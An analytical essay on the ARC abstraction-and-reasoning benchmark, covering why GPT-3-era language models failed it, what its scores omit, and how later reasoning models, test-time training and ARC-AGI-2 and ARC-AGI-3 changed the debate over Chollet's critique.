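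Chollet and colleagues analysed all the 2020 submissions together and found that 49 of the 100 private tasks had each been solved by at least one team, and that all of those teams had used some form of brute-force program search. (ARC Prize had earlier put the share at over 50%.) Chollet and colleagues concluded that a large part of the dataset carries no useful signal about progress towards AGI.

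They also say that combining all the entries could technically have scored 49% in 2020. The count doesn't establish this, because the 49 tasks are those that at least one team solved, and a combined program would have had to choose which team's answer to trust on each task, with only three tries. Real combinations scored lower. *Awesome ARC* lists one that joined the first- and third-placed programs and solved 29 tasks. Separately they had solved 21 and 19, so they overlapped on about 11 tasks at most, which suggests that success depended a good deal on which operations each programmer had thought of. The 49% is still an important estimate of what share of tasks a short chain of handwritten operations can solve if somebody has written the right ones.

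The other 51 tasks favour Chollet, because no entry solved them even though entrants could write any operation they liked. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* expresses doubt that this kind of search would get anywhere near human performance, even with many more operations, because there is no fixed limit on the possible ARC tasks. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes the 2020 solvers more positively, as a reminder that search can make up for weak learned priors on a subset of the tasks. So ARC did contain shortcuts, as Chollet had feared, but they worked on only about half the tasks.

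Another weakness is that entrants could learn about the hidden tasks from their scores. Kaggle contests usually show a running score on part of the hidden data and keep the rest for the final ranking, but Weights & Biases reports that this one used all 100 hidden tasks for the running score. An entrant could add an operation, submit the program and see whether the score went up. If it didn't, the time limit was a reason to remove the operation. Over many submissions, the program would adapt to tasks its author had never seen. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the four competitions up to 2024 gave out some 10,000 scores on these 100 tasks, and each score could reveal a little about them.

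This probably made the 2020 scores higher than they would have been on fresh tasks, though nobody has measured by how much. If so, the programs would have solved fewer than 20% of new puzzles, which supports Chollet's case against existing methods. It also weakens the case for ARC as a test, because Chollet himself required that a good test be impossible to prepare for.

### What an ARC score leaves out

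An ARC score is the percentage of tasks that a system solves. It doesn't measure how efficiently the system learns to solve them, and it looks very much like a measure of realized skill. Yet in the paper that introduced ARC, Chollet writes that "comparing maximum realized skill does not constitute an intelligence comparison".

ARC's score ranks solvers by efficiency if they all start with the same priors. Every solver gets the same few demonstrations, so one that solves more tasks has turned the same information into more skill. This explains why Chollet took such care over the list of priors a solver needs. But the scoring doesn't check which priors a solver actually has, so a program with 142 operations made for ARC gets the same credit for a solved task as a child who has only Core Knowledge.

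ARC would count this task as fully solved, but Chollet's formula would give icecuber's program a very low score. Picking two operations in order from a list of 142 takes about 14 bits. If writing the same solution from nothing would take 1,000 bits, the program already contained about 98.6% of the solution before it received the first demonstration. Its score on the task could then not exceed 0.014 / 0.986, or about 0.014. The 1,000 bits are a guess, and a person who already has the ideas of an object and a swap would also have high priors on this puzzle. The difference in ARC scores between people and the 2020 programs came from puzzles that short chains of the programmers' operations could not solve.

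The score also doesn't reflect how many demonstrations a solver needed. Every solver sees all of them, so one that understood a task from a single example does no better than one that needed four. An answer with one wrong cell is marked the same as an answer that missed the rule. Chollet listed this all-or-nothing marking among ARC's weaknesses and suggested a different format, in which the solver could keep asking for new test grids and get feedback on each answer until it was reliably right. The score would be the amount of feedback the solver needed, which he called a more direct measure of intelligence as he had defined it.

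Chollet also admitted that ARC has no measure of generalization difficulty, either for single tasks or for the evaluation set as a whole, which limits what anyone can conclude from a score. He designed the tasks to require broad generalization but had no measurement showing that they did, and the 49 tasks solved by brute force suggest that many required less than he had hoped. He planned to estimate difficulty from human performance, assuming that tasks people find harder require more generalization. That assumption is doubtful because some tasks turned out to be easy for AI and hard for people.

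Chollet also had not established ARC's validity, which in psychology means whether results on a test predict anything else. An IQ test is useful because people who do well on it tend to do well at other things. Chollet cited this as a reason to expect that a program with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of other tasks from a few demonstrations. His objection about chess could be raised here too, since a machine may acquire its skill at grid puzzles differently from people. Chollet saw the parallel and wrote that his claims were "highly speculative and may well prove fully incorrect", like Newell's hopes for chess, especially if ARC had unforeseen shortcuts.

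On ARC, icecuber's 2020 program scored well above GPT-3, which got 0%. Hardly anyone would conclude that a list of 142 grid operations was closer to general intelligence than GPT-3, and icecuber did not claim it was. At the low end of the scale, then, a higher score need not mean a more general system, since a good programmer could reach 20% without building one. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the system may be unable to work out new rules, or may work them out and then fail to produce a perfect grid.

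## Why language models of the GPT-3 period failed ARC

GPT-3 may have scored 0% on ARC because it could not work out new rules, or only because it could not handle coloured grids written as long strings of digits. There is little direct evidence about GPT-3 itself, but in 2023 several groups tested later models on ARC by direct prompting. Those models solved many more puzzles when the grids were written in a better format, but they still failed to solve most of them.

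### Where the 0% comes from

The 2024 report by Chollet and colleagues gives the figure in a single sentence, without a source. It does not explain how the grids were written as text, how many tries the model had, or what happened to puzzles too long for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) contains the phrase "0% with GPT-3 in 2020", but 2020 may be the year of the model rather than the year of the test. No account from 2020 or 2021 of anyone testing GPT-3 on ARC has turned up, though one may exist.

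The figure is still believable. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* reports that a GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters solved none of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, and one with 6.7 billion solved two. In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave all 800 public puzzles to text-davinci-001, a variant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. It solved 11. Most systems solve two to four times as many training puzzles as evaluation puzzles, so perhaps two to four of the 11 came from the evaluation set, which would be 1% or less. The original GPT-3 probably scored between 0 and 1%.

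Chollet explains the failure with an account of language models he calls "memorize, fetch, apply". In this account, a model absorbs millions of small programs from human text and fetches the one that matches the prompt. But it cannot combine them into a new program, and every ARC puzzle is supposed to need a new one.

The other explanation is that GPT-3 could not read the puzzles properly or could not write out the answers. If so, a better format should raise later models' scores a good deal. If Chollet is right, neither reformatting the grids nor more training of the same kind should help much.

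### A grid as a string of digits

GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens had to hold both the puzzle and the answer. A typical puzzle has eight grids, two for each of three demonstrations plus the test input and its output. If the tester puts a comma after each digit, every cell takes two tokens.

```
 9 × 10 grids:   8 ×  90 =   720 cells   →   1,440 tokens
20 × 20 grids:   8 × 400 = 3,200 cells   →   6,400 tokens
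```

A puzzle with grids of the median size, 9 by 10, therefore fits, with some room for instructions. One with 20 by 20 grids is three times too long. The largest square grids that fit are 11 by 11. With spaces in place of the commas, the limit is about 15 by 15, because GPT-3's tokenizer joins each space to the digit after it and a cell then takes only one token. *ARC LLMs*, a set of results on the code-sharing site GitHub, gives a mean length of 2,242 tokens for training puzzles written with commas, so in that format the average puzzle was too long for GPT-3. (A few very long puzzles may account for much of that average.)

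Many puzzles did not fit in GPT-3's context window, so it could not have solved them however capable it was. But the window cannot explain a score of zero, because many other puzzles did fit. If only 150 of the 400 evaluation puzzles fitted and GPT-3 had a 5% chance of solving each, it would have failed all 150 only about once in 2,000 attempts. A longer window also helped later models less than one might expect. The puzzles that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solved averaged 600 tokens, although its window was twice as long as GPT-3's. Short puzzles may be easier, or these models may have been bad at using long prompts. *ARC LLMs* suggests that both are partly true.

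Another difficulty, besides length, is that a language model reads a grid row by row. In a grid ten cells wide, with commas between the digits, two neighbouring cells in a row are two tokens apart, but a cell and the one below it are at least 20 tokens apart. A vertical line that a person would see at a glance appears in the model's input as the same digit recurring at regular intervals in a long string.

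Tokenization can also make ARC harder for language models. Some tokenizers merge neighbouring digits, so that "8686" becomes "86" and "86", which obscures rules about single digits. Mirchandani and colleagues blame this for many language models scoring at or near zero on the version of ARC in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 text-based tasks, because that version has no spaces between the digits. If GPT-3 was tested on grids written the same way, the missing spaces alone could have ruined the result.

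A model could also infer many rules correctly and still score close to zero, because one wrong cell fails the puzzle. If a model inferred a rule perfectly but had an independent 5% chance of an error in each cell, it would get a 90-cell grid completely right about 1% of the time. With a 1% chance of error in each cell, it would succeed about 40% of the time.

The smaller GPT-3 models do not seem to have been in that position, though. One produced an output grid of the right size for only 42 of the 800 public puzzles and the other for 85, counting puzzles too long to attempt as failures. GPT-4, tested in the same way, did so for 567. A model that gets the size wrong has missed the rule or lost track of the rows, which is a more serious error than getting a cell or two wrong.

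GPT-3 also had only about three demonstrations to learn from, far fewer than in most of OpenAI's few-shot tests. That doesn't excuse its failure, because ARC is meant to test learning from very few examples.

### What later models solved

The table shows how many of the 800 public puzzles each model solved when prompted directly. The first column of results counts only a model's first try.

| Model | *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* | Mirchandani and colleagues |
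|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Babbage, 1.3 billion parameters | 2 | – |
| GPT-3 Curie, 6.7 billion parameters | 3 | – |
| text-davinci-001 | – | 11 |
| LLaMA-65B, from Meta | 23 | – |
| PaLM, from Google | – | 42 |
| text-davinci-002 | – | 64 |
| text-davinci-003 | – | 85 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 26 | – |
| GPT-4 | 74 | 77 |

Like GPT-3, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-003 and LLaMA-65B had fixed weights and no search program. Yet text-davinci-003 solved almost eight times as many puzzles as text-davinci-001, and LLaMA-65B solved 23 with little more than a third of GPT-3's parameters. So GPT-3's failure was not due to a fixed limit on networks of its size and kind.

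Sceptics reply that a model could have memorized the puzzles and their solutions, which had been on the public web since 2019. Mirchandani and colleagues tested this by replacing the ten digits with ten tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. In one draw, "falls" stood for 8 and "Chev" for 9. A model that had only memorized strings of digits would have solved almost nothing. Over five draws, text-davinci-003 solved an average of 44 puzzles, about half as many as with digits.

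The lost half is harder to interpret, because the model may have memorized some of those answers or may simply have handled familiar symbols better than odd ones. *ARC LLMs* describes an informal check that favours the second explanation. Replacing digits with random tokens such as "am" and "sure", and also swapping rows with columns, lowered the models' scores by only two or three percentage points.

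Mirchandani and colleagues also generated new problems that no model could have memorized. Each problem applied a chain of operations, such as reversing, shifting or swapping, to a sequence of tokens, and the model had to infer the change from examples. Text-davinci-003 was right 75% of the time, and text-davinci-001 60%. These averages overstate the models' ability, because the settings included sequences of one token and chains of no operations. Nearly a third of the settings were trivial in one of these ways, if every combination counted equally. Even so, text-davinci-001 could apparently infer some rules for rearranging sequences, although it solved barely 1% of ARC.

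Chollet could argue that the puzzles these models solved needed only a stored program, such as one for reflecting a grid. This is plausible, since GPT-4 solved 59 training puzzles on its first try but only 15 of the harder evaluation puzzles. But the argument is circular unless someone decides beforehand which puzzles need a new program, and ARC has no measure of generalization difficulty for deciding this.

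The results also seem to contradict Chollet and colleagues, who write that models predicting the output grid directly first scored above zero in late 2023. They credit Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, who retrained a model on each puzzle before it answered. Mirchandani and colleagues had already reported 85 solved puzzles in July 2023. Chollet and colleagues probably mean the private puzzles. Entrants had to run their programs on those without internet access, which ruled out OpenAI's models. Mirchandani and colleagues used public puzzles, half of which came from the easier training set.

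GPT-4's first-try score on the public evaluation puzzles alone was just under 4%, and Chollet describes its ARC score as "near 0", so the two sides disagree less about the numbers than their wording suggests. Chollet also points out that brute-force search had done far better years before. Icecuber's program solved 160 of the same 400 puzzles, though Icecuber had first solved 100 of the 400 by hand.

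But the language models solved some puzzles by means that such programs lacked. In the tests in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, with three tries at each puzzle, GPT-4 solved 85 training puzzles and a program-search system called DreamCoder solved 70, but GPT-4 solved only 37% of the puzzles that DreamCoder solved.

### Finding the objects for the model

Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, tested the effect of format directly. They chose 50 of the easiest puzzles, all of which their own program, ARGA, had solved with a set of 15 operations. When they wrote the cells as digits with no separator, GPT-4 solved 5. When they put a vertical bar between the digits and changed nothing else, it solved 11. When they used colour names and added two worked examples of similar puzzles, it solved 13.

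They then turned puzzles with clearly horizontal or vertical objects by 90 degrees. The rule stayed the same, and a person would hardly notice the difference, but the model did much worse when the objects were vertical and so were scattered through the text. One would expect this if the model had trouble finding the objects.

In the most informative experiment, Xu and colleagues had another program, ARGA, find the objects and gave GPT-4 a description of them instead of the raw grid. GPT-4 then solved 23 of the 50 puzzles, up from 13. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had often failed because it could not pick the objects out of the text. But it still failed 27 puzzles after ARGA had found the objects for it, even though those puzzles were known to be solvable using 15 simple operations.

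Xu and colleagues got a similar result with puzzles they made on a single row of cells, which has no vertical objects to scatter when written as text. GPT-4 did better on these than on ordinary grids but was far from perfect. When given descriptions of the objects, it solved nearly every puzzle of many types.

Whether this excuses the model depends on what one thinks ARC should test. Chollet lists objects among the notions a solver should have from the start, so a sceptic can say that a model that can't find them lacks something basic. A defender can reply that the model may have the notion but be unable to apply it to a string of digits. The experiment gives the defender some support, because GPT-4 used the objects well once it was given them.

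Xu and colleagues also read GPT-4's explanations and found correct reasoning for only 3 of its 13 correct answers. For some puzzles, it gave no reasoning. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 reached some answers without inferring the rule, because a model's written explanation may not describe how it produced the grid.

Letting the model read the grid in more than one direction can also help with the layout. In *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, GPT-4's score on the evaluation puzzles rose from 15 to 32 when it also received rotated and transposed copies. But it had three tries with the copies and one without, so the extra tries may account for some of the gain.

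Results on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles grouped by concept, provide less support for defending the models. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell built it to test whether a system that solves one puzzle about, say, inside and outside can solve others about the same idea. GPT-4 did poorly in their tests. In a follow-up, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), a more informative prompt raised GPT-4's score, but it still scored well below people and below the winning program from the 2020 Kaggle competition. In the same study, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, solved only a quarter of the simplest puzzles when given them as pictures. If text had been the main obstacle, pictures should have helped, although GPT-4V may have been bad at reading pictures too.

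### Puzzles that need no picture

One can also avoid the problem of layout by choosing puzzles that suit text from the start. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test, shows a three-by-three arrangement of figures with one missing. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replaced the figures with digits. A simple problem of this kind might look like this:

```
[5]  [6]  [7]
[2]  [3]  [4]
[6]  [7]  [?]
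```

Each row counts up by one, so the answer is 8. Harder problems combine up to three rules. Webb and colleagues tested variants of GPT-3 with no training on the task and no solved problems in the prompt. The models matched or outperformed college students in most conditions, and the researchers concluded that large language models had acquired a general ability to solve analogy problems.

This result counts against the view that models of this kind could not infer a rule from a few cases. The same family of models did much worse on ARC, but the matrix problems are easier for a language model in two ways. They are short, with answers a few digits long, whereas the median ARC answer has 90 cells. Their rules also come from a small set, such as counting up or repeating the same items in every row, and sequences that follow such rules are common in text. Because the tasks differ in both format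 and familiarity of the rules, comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

Analogies between strings of letters come closer to separating the two. For example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, most people say that *pqr* changes to *pqs*. Melanie Mitchell, who about 30 years earlier had written Copycat, a program that handled such problems, tried them on GPT-3 in August 2020. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* cites her post for the claim that language models could not solve these problems, but she found GPT-3 often impressive, though prone to errors that no person would make.

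Webb and colleagues later reported strong results on letter strings as well, and their critics responded by altering the alphabet. For example, a prompt might state that the alphabet now begins *x, f, m, q*. The letter after *f* is then *m*, and the rule "move the last letter one step forward" works as before, so only the alphabet is unfamiliar. Hodel and West found that GPT-3 failed on simple variations of the original problems, while people continued to do well. Lewis and Mitchell compared people with three GPT models on such altered problems and found that people's scores stayed high while the models' scores fell sharply.

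Webb and colleagues answered that an altered alphabet also requires the model to count, because it has to find a letter's position in an arbitrary list, and that language models were bad at counting. They reported that GPT-4 could solve the altered problems when it was able to write and run code.

That is a reasonable explanation of the models' errors, but it does little to defend GPT-3, which had no such help. Accepting it also means accepting part of the critics' argument, because someone who has understood "the next one along" can apply it to any ordered list, while the models could apply it reliably only to the list they knew. The effect was milder in the ARC experiment with random symbols, where text-davinci-003 still solved about half of the puzzles it had solved before. Both results suggest that the rules these models had learned were only partly independent of the material they were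 learned from.

### Whether ARC is a test of vision

People look at ARC puzzles, but language models receive them as text. Nobody would test a person by reading out 720 digits, so a model may fail because it lacks something like eyesight. In 2024, *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* defended the use of text, arguing that no image system yet had the broad abilities that language models get from varied text.

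*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), which *PotARCin* (2026) cites, treats each puzzle as turning one image into another. Its image network was trained from scratch on ARC puzzles, with no language, and then trained further on the demonstrations of each test puzzle. The network solved about 60% of ARC-AGI-1. So a system can do well on ARC without the knowledge in web text, provided that it takes in the grid as a two-dimensional object. But the extra training on each puzzle is the kind of adaptation that Chollet thinks GPT-3 lacked, so the result can't be credited to vision alone.

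*Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* gave newer models ConceptARC puzzles as text and as images, and asked for the rule as well as the grid. The models got far more grids right with text than with images, but the rules they stated for the text versions were often based on superficial features. With images, many of the rules they stated were the intended ones, even though they got fewer grids right. Scoring only the grids would therefore overrate the models on text and underrate them on images.

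The same could be true of GPT-3 in either direction. To find out, someone would need to look at the rules it could state and the wrong grids it produced, but neither seems to have been published.

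## What later success on ARC says about the critique

In 2024 GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main language model, solved 5% of a hidden set of ARC puzzles by direct prompting. By the end of that year OpenAI's o3 had solved 87.5% of the same set, and in 2026 several models solve more than 90% of ARC-AGI-1. These models descend from GPT-3, but they also work through each puzzle before answering, which GPT-3 did not do under direct prompting. Sceptics credit the improvement to this extra work, while their opponents credit the pretrained network that does it.

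### The scores

ARC-AGI-1, the original test, has two hidden sets of 100 puzzles. The Kaggle contests use the private set. Commercial models run on their makers' computers, so ARC Prize tests them on a semi-private set, which those companies could in principle have recorded. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) has harder puzzles in the same format. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) uses small video games instead of puzzles and has a different scoring rule, so its percentages are not comparable with those from the first two tests.

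Chollet and colleagues report the 2024 results, except those for o3, which ARC Prize announced in December 2024. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) collects results on the first two tests up to February 2026, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the cost of the winning 2025 entry. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score on those tests. The sources for ARC-AGI-3 are the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

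| Date | System | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle or game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o, direct prompting | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 5% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, writing programs | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 43% | up to $10,000 for the whole run |
| November 2024 | The ARChitects, retraining on each puzzle | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5% | at most $0.10 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 75.7% | up to $10,000 for the whole run |
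| December 2024 | o3 preview, more computation | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 87.5% | about $4,500 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | ARC-AGI-1, leaderboard | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-1, leaderboard | about 96% | $7.17 |
| November 2025 | NVARC, retraining on each puzzle | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24% | $0.20 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2, leaderboard | 84.6% | $13.62 |
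| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | over 90% on each | – |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 62.7% | about $475 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's settings | 99.9% | about $340 |

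The costs for Astra are the price of the whole run divided by the 55 semi-private games. A harness is the program that shows a model the game's state and sends the model's moves to the game.

### How the systems adapt to a puzzle

Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% on ARC by having GPT-4o write programs. He showed it a puzzle's demonstrations and asked thousands of times for a Python program that would turn each input into its output. He then ran every program on the demonstrations and had GPT-4o try to repair the most promising failures. If a program reproduced the demonstrated outputs, he ran it on the test grid.

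This works because a wrong program usually fails on the puzzle's demonstrations. Suppose that GPT-4o writes a correct program once in 1,000 attempts. A single attempt will almost always fail, but 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one correct program, which the demonstrations help to identify. More attempts always help, so Chollet and colleagues say that a score now means little unless readers know how much computation produced it. They estimated that Greenblatt's method could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle.

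The ARChitects, who won the 2024 contest, retrained a network on the puzzle itself. This method, called test-time training, works as follows:

1. Take a pretrained language model (theirs had 8 billion parameters) and train it on a large number of ARC-like puzzles.
2. When a new puzzle arrives, turn its few demonstrations into many examples by changing them in ways that keep the rule recognizable, such as rotating the grids or swapping colours.
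3. Adjust the model's weights on those examples.
4. Have the adjusted model predict the output grid for several altered versions of the test input, and prefer an answer that stays the same across them.

Retraining produces a separate version of the model for each puzzle. Chollet and colleagues describe this as related to program search. Program search combines a few general operations in long chains, whereas retraining makes shallower combinations of the many specialized functions already in the network.

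OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. On an ARC puzzle, it might generate the rule "turn every 2 into a 4", check it against the second demonstration, and try another rule when that one fails. Developers train this behaviour by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and the training program raises the probability of the steps that led to correct answers. The weights stay fixed during the test, so everything the model works out about the puzzle is in the text it has written and the values it computes from that text.

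### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

ARC-AGI-2 is harder to solve with short chains of handwritten operations, which had solved much of ARC-AGI-1. Its puzzles often need several steps that each depend on the one before, or rules that apply differently depending on context. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The designers tested more than 400 untrained people. The average person scored 60%, according to Vahdati and colleagues, and about 75% of those who attempted a given puzzle solved it.

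Vahdati and colleagues found that systems of every type at first did two to three times worse on the harder test than on ARC-AGI-1, and took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on combining rules. GPT-5.6 Sol undercut that conclusion within months by scoring over 90% on both tests. Search without neural networks could also still solve some of the new puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report a score of 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Their paper is self-published, and the public puzzles may be easier than the private ones.

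### Whether ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency

An ARC-AGI-3 game comes with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has a handful of actions, and must find out what those actions do and what counts as winning. The games require only Core Knowledge and avoid letters, numbers and familiar symbols. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

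The score for a level depends on how many actions the player took, compared with a typical person who completed it on first seeing the game:

```
level score = (human actions / AI actions)²
```

A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The rule allows a small bonus for beating the human figure. In a game with five levels, the first level counts for 1/15 of the game's score and the last for 5/15. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

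Scoring the number of actions a solver takes on first contact with a game is much closer to Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence than scoring the percentage of puzzles solved. The number of actions roughly measures experience, one of the two quantities in the denominator of his formula. Chollet also suggested in 2019 that a better test would score how much feedback a solver needed. But an action does not provide a fixed amount of relevant information, because a single move may reveal anything from nothing to the whole game.

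The score still omits priors, the other quantity in the denominator. A model that had trained on a thousand similar games would need few actions, and ARC-AGI-3 would score it as efficient. The designers try to prevent this by making each game novel. One check is whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Taken literally, this catches only near-duplicates. A program that solves both games must be at least about as long as the longer of the two shortest solutions, so it can be half their combined length only if it is roughly the shortest solution to each game.

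The squared rule also exaggerates changes in ability. A model that finished every level of every game with three times the human number of actions would score 11%. If it then learned to match the human number, its score would rise to 100%, even though it had solved no more levels. A model that completed only the first level in one game out of 13, using the human number of actions, would score 0.5%. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Astra are therefore better evidence that there was a large improvement than of how large it was.

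"Humans can solve 100%" again describes a group. Ten people try each game, and a game qualifies if at least two of them finish it. The formula's typical person is drawn only from those who completed the level, which makes the comparison harder for machines. Even so, Astra with OpenAI's settings used fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says it had expected efficiency to still separate people from AI even after models could finish the games.

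### Why one model has two scores

Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with a second harness. The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The second harness uses features that OpenAI offers to its customers, which keep the private reasoning between moves and condense older material when the record gets long.

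The difference resembles the dispute over how to write ARC puzzles as text, because a low score may again reflect the format more than the model. In spring 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation analysed 160 recorded games by two earlier models, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In a game labelled cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 identified the actions that rotate a container and pour paint, but never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring. No leading model got past the first level of that game in the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solves all six levels once it can keep its reasoning.

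OpenAI reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with these settings, compared with 7.8% on the leaderboard. That is about a fivefold increase, but the title of OpenAI's article mentions a threefold one, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

Chollet considers such settings fair. The Decoder reports that he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general features that were not developed for it and that every customer can use. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives more weight to the objection that rival developers cannot use OpenAI's software. That objection matters more for ranking companies than for judging what a model can learn. People who play the games remember what they were just thinking, so the 99.9% is arguably the fairer score to compare with theirs. ARC Prize publishes both scores and says a future AGI should manage with the standard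 harness.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none". Astra could still write visible notes over a game's many turns, so this score doesn't show that long reasoning hardly matters. In the standard harness it scored 35.2% with no private reasoning and only 17.5% with a little, perhaps because having no private reasoning led it to do more of its work in notes that survived to the next move. Astra with its reasoning turned off is also different from a network that has only had pretraining.

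### The sceptics' reading

Sceptics can point to GPT-4o, which solved 5% of the semi-private puzzles when it answered directly and 43% when it searched for programs, with the same weights both times. Chollet and colleagues report that at the end of 2024 no system that predicted grids without adapting to the puzzle scored above 11%, while systems that retrained on each puzzle passed 50%. The 11% must refer to a particular test set or kind of entry, because the same report lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on the semi-private set with direct prompting. In 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* still described the latest models as poor at ARC-AGI-1 when they cannot adapt, though it gave no figure.

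On this reading, the critique of GPT-3 was right. Four years of larger networks and more text barely raised the score, and it rose when developers added the missing part. Chollet revised his view of the new systems but not of the old ones. In December 2024 he did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. In January 2025 he said that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows non-zero fluid intelligence, or some ability to deal with the unfamiliar, but not necessarily much.

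Adaptation can also solve some ARC puzzles with hardly any pretraining. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC, a network that learns only from the puzzle it is solving, reaches about 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1. It has 76,000 parameters, less than a two-millionth as many as GPT-3. The Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly refines its answer, reached 45% with 7 million parameters. In 2024, a search through handwritten operations, with no neural network, scored 40%, almost as much as Greenblatt's search with GPT-4o. So up to about that level, a large language model added little that other methods could not.

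The April 2026 revision of *ARC-AGI-3* also argues that reasoning models still work well only where the network already has enough knowledge of the field and where answers could be checked exactly during training, whereas people can reason about things they know little about. The recorded games from that spring fit this description. Models repeatedly mistook an unfamiliar game for Tetris, Breakout or Sokoban and wasted their moves on the wrong theory. This looks very much like the task recognition Chollet had seen in GPT-3.

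Five months later Astra learned games it had presumably never seen, in fewer moves than people needed. The same paper had defined beating the benchmark as matching human efficiency when playing the private games for the first time, and Astra met that standard on the semi-private games with OpenAI's settings. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalization but does not call Astra AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. It had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

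### The opponents' reading

Supporters of scaling can reply that the missing part was a small addition. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, the systems at the top of the table are pretrained transformers like GPT-3 with further training. Their weights do not change while they work on a puzzle. Chollet told Patel in 2024 that a frozen language model learns nothing on the fly. The success of reasoning models is hard to reconcile with that claim unless writing down intermediate conclusions counts as learning, in which case a frozen network can learn.

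Even the added part is connected to GPT-3. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, outside researchers first got GPT-3 to write out steps before answering, and OpenAI later built this technique into o1, the predecessor of o3. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning in OpenAI Five, before GPT-3. Whether combining the two counts as a "fundamentally new idea" is partly a matter of taste. Nobody had made the combination work on ARC before 2024, but it did not require researchers to abandon the network or its pretraining.

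The speed of progress also favours those who see GPT-3 as a step toward general intelligence. o3 scored 87.5% four years and seven months after GPT-3, whereas Chollet had not expected anyone to solve ARC fully within ten years of the 2020 contest. Small systems do surprisingly well, but none comes near 90%. The image network trained from scratch on ARC puzzles reached only about 60%. A defender can argue that a model gets its ideas from pretraining and tests them by reasoning, so a small network with the same reasoning training would have few ideas worth testing.

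Astra's notes illustrate how hard it is to divide the credit between symbolic models and neural networks. During the games, Astra invented a shorthand for where objects were, how they interacted and its planned moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found this "extraordinarily" vindicating, because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. But Astra is a neural network, and it devised the symbols itself. Marcus adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works or how robust this ability is.

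These results undermine two strong claims. The first is that larger pretraining alone would beat ARC by now, which the results from models that cannot adapt show was wrong. The second is that a network trained mainly on text could never do more than interpolate between familiar cases. To defend that claim against the results on the games, someone would have to argue that the games were not really unfamiliar.

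### Training on similar puzzles

ARC Prize reported in 2024 that OpenAI had trained the version of o3 it tested on 75% of the public training puzzles, or about 300. This is a limited objection to o3's score, because Chollet made those puzzles public so that solvers could learn the format and the priors from them, and the hidden puzzles follow different rules. But GPT-3 had no such training, so part of the gap between the two models' scores may come from o3's earlier exposure to this kind of puzzle.

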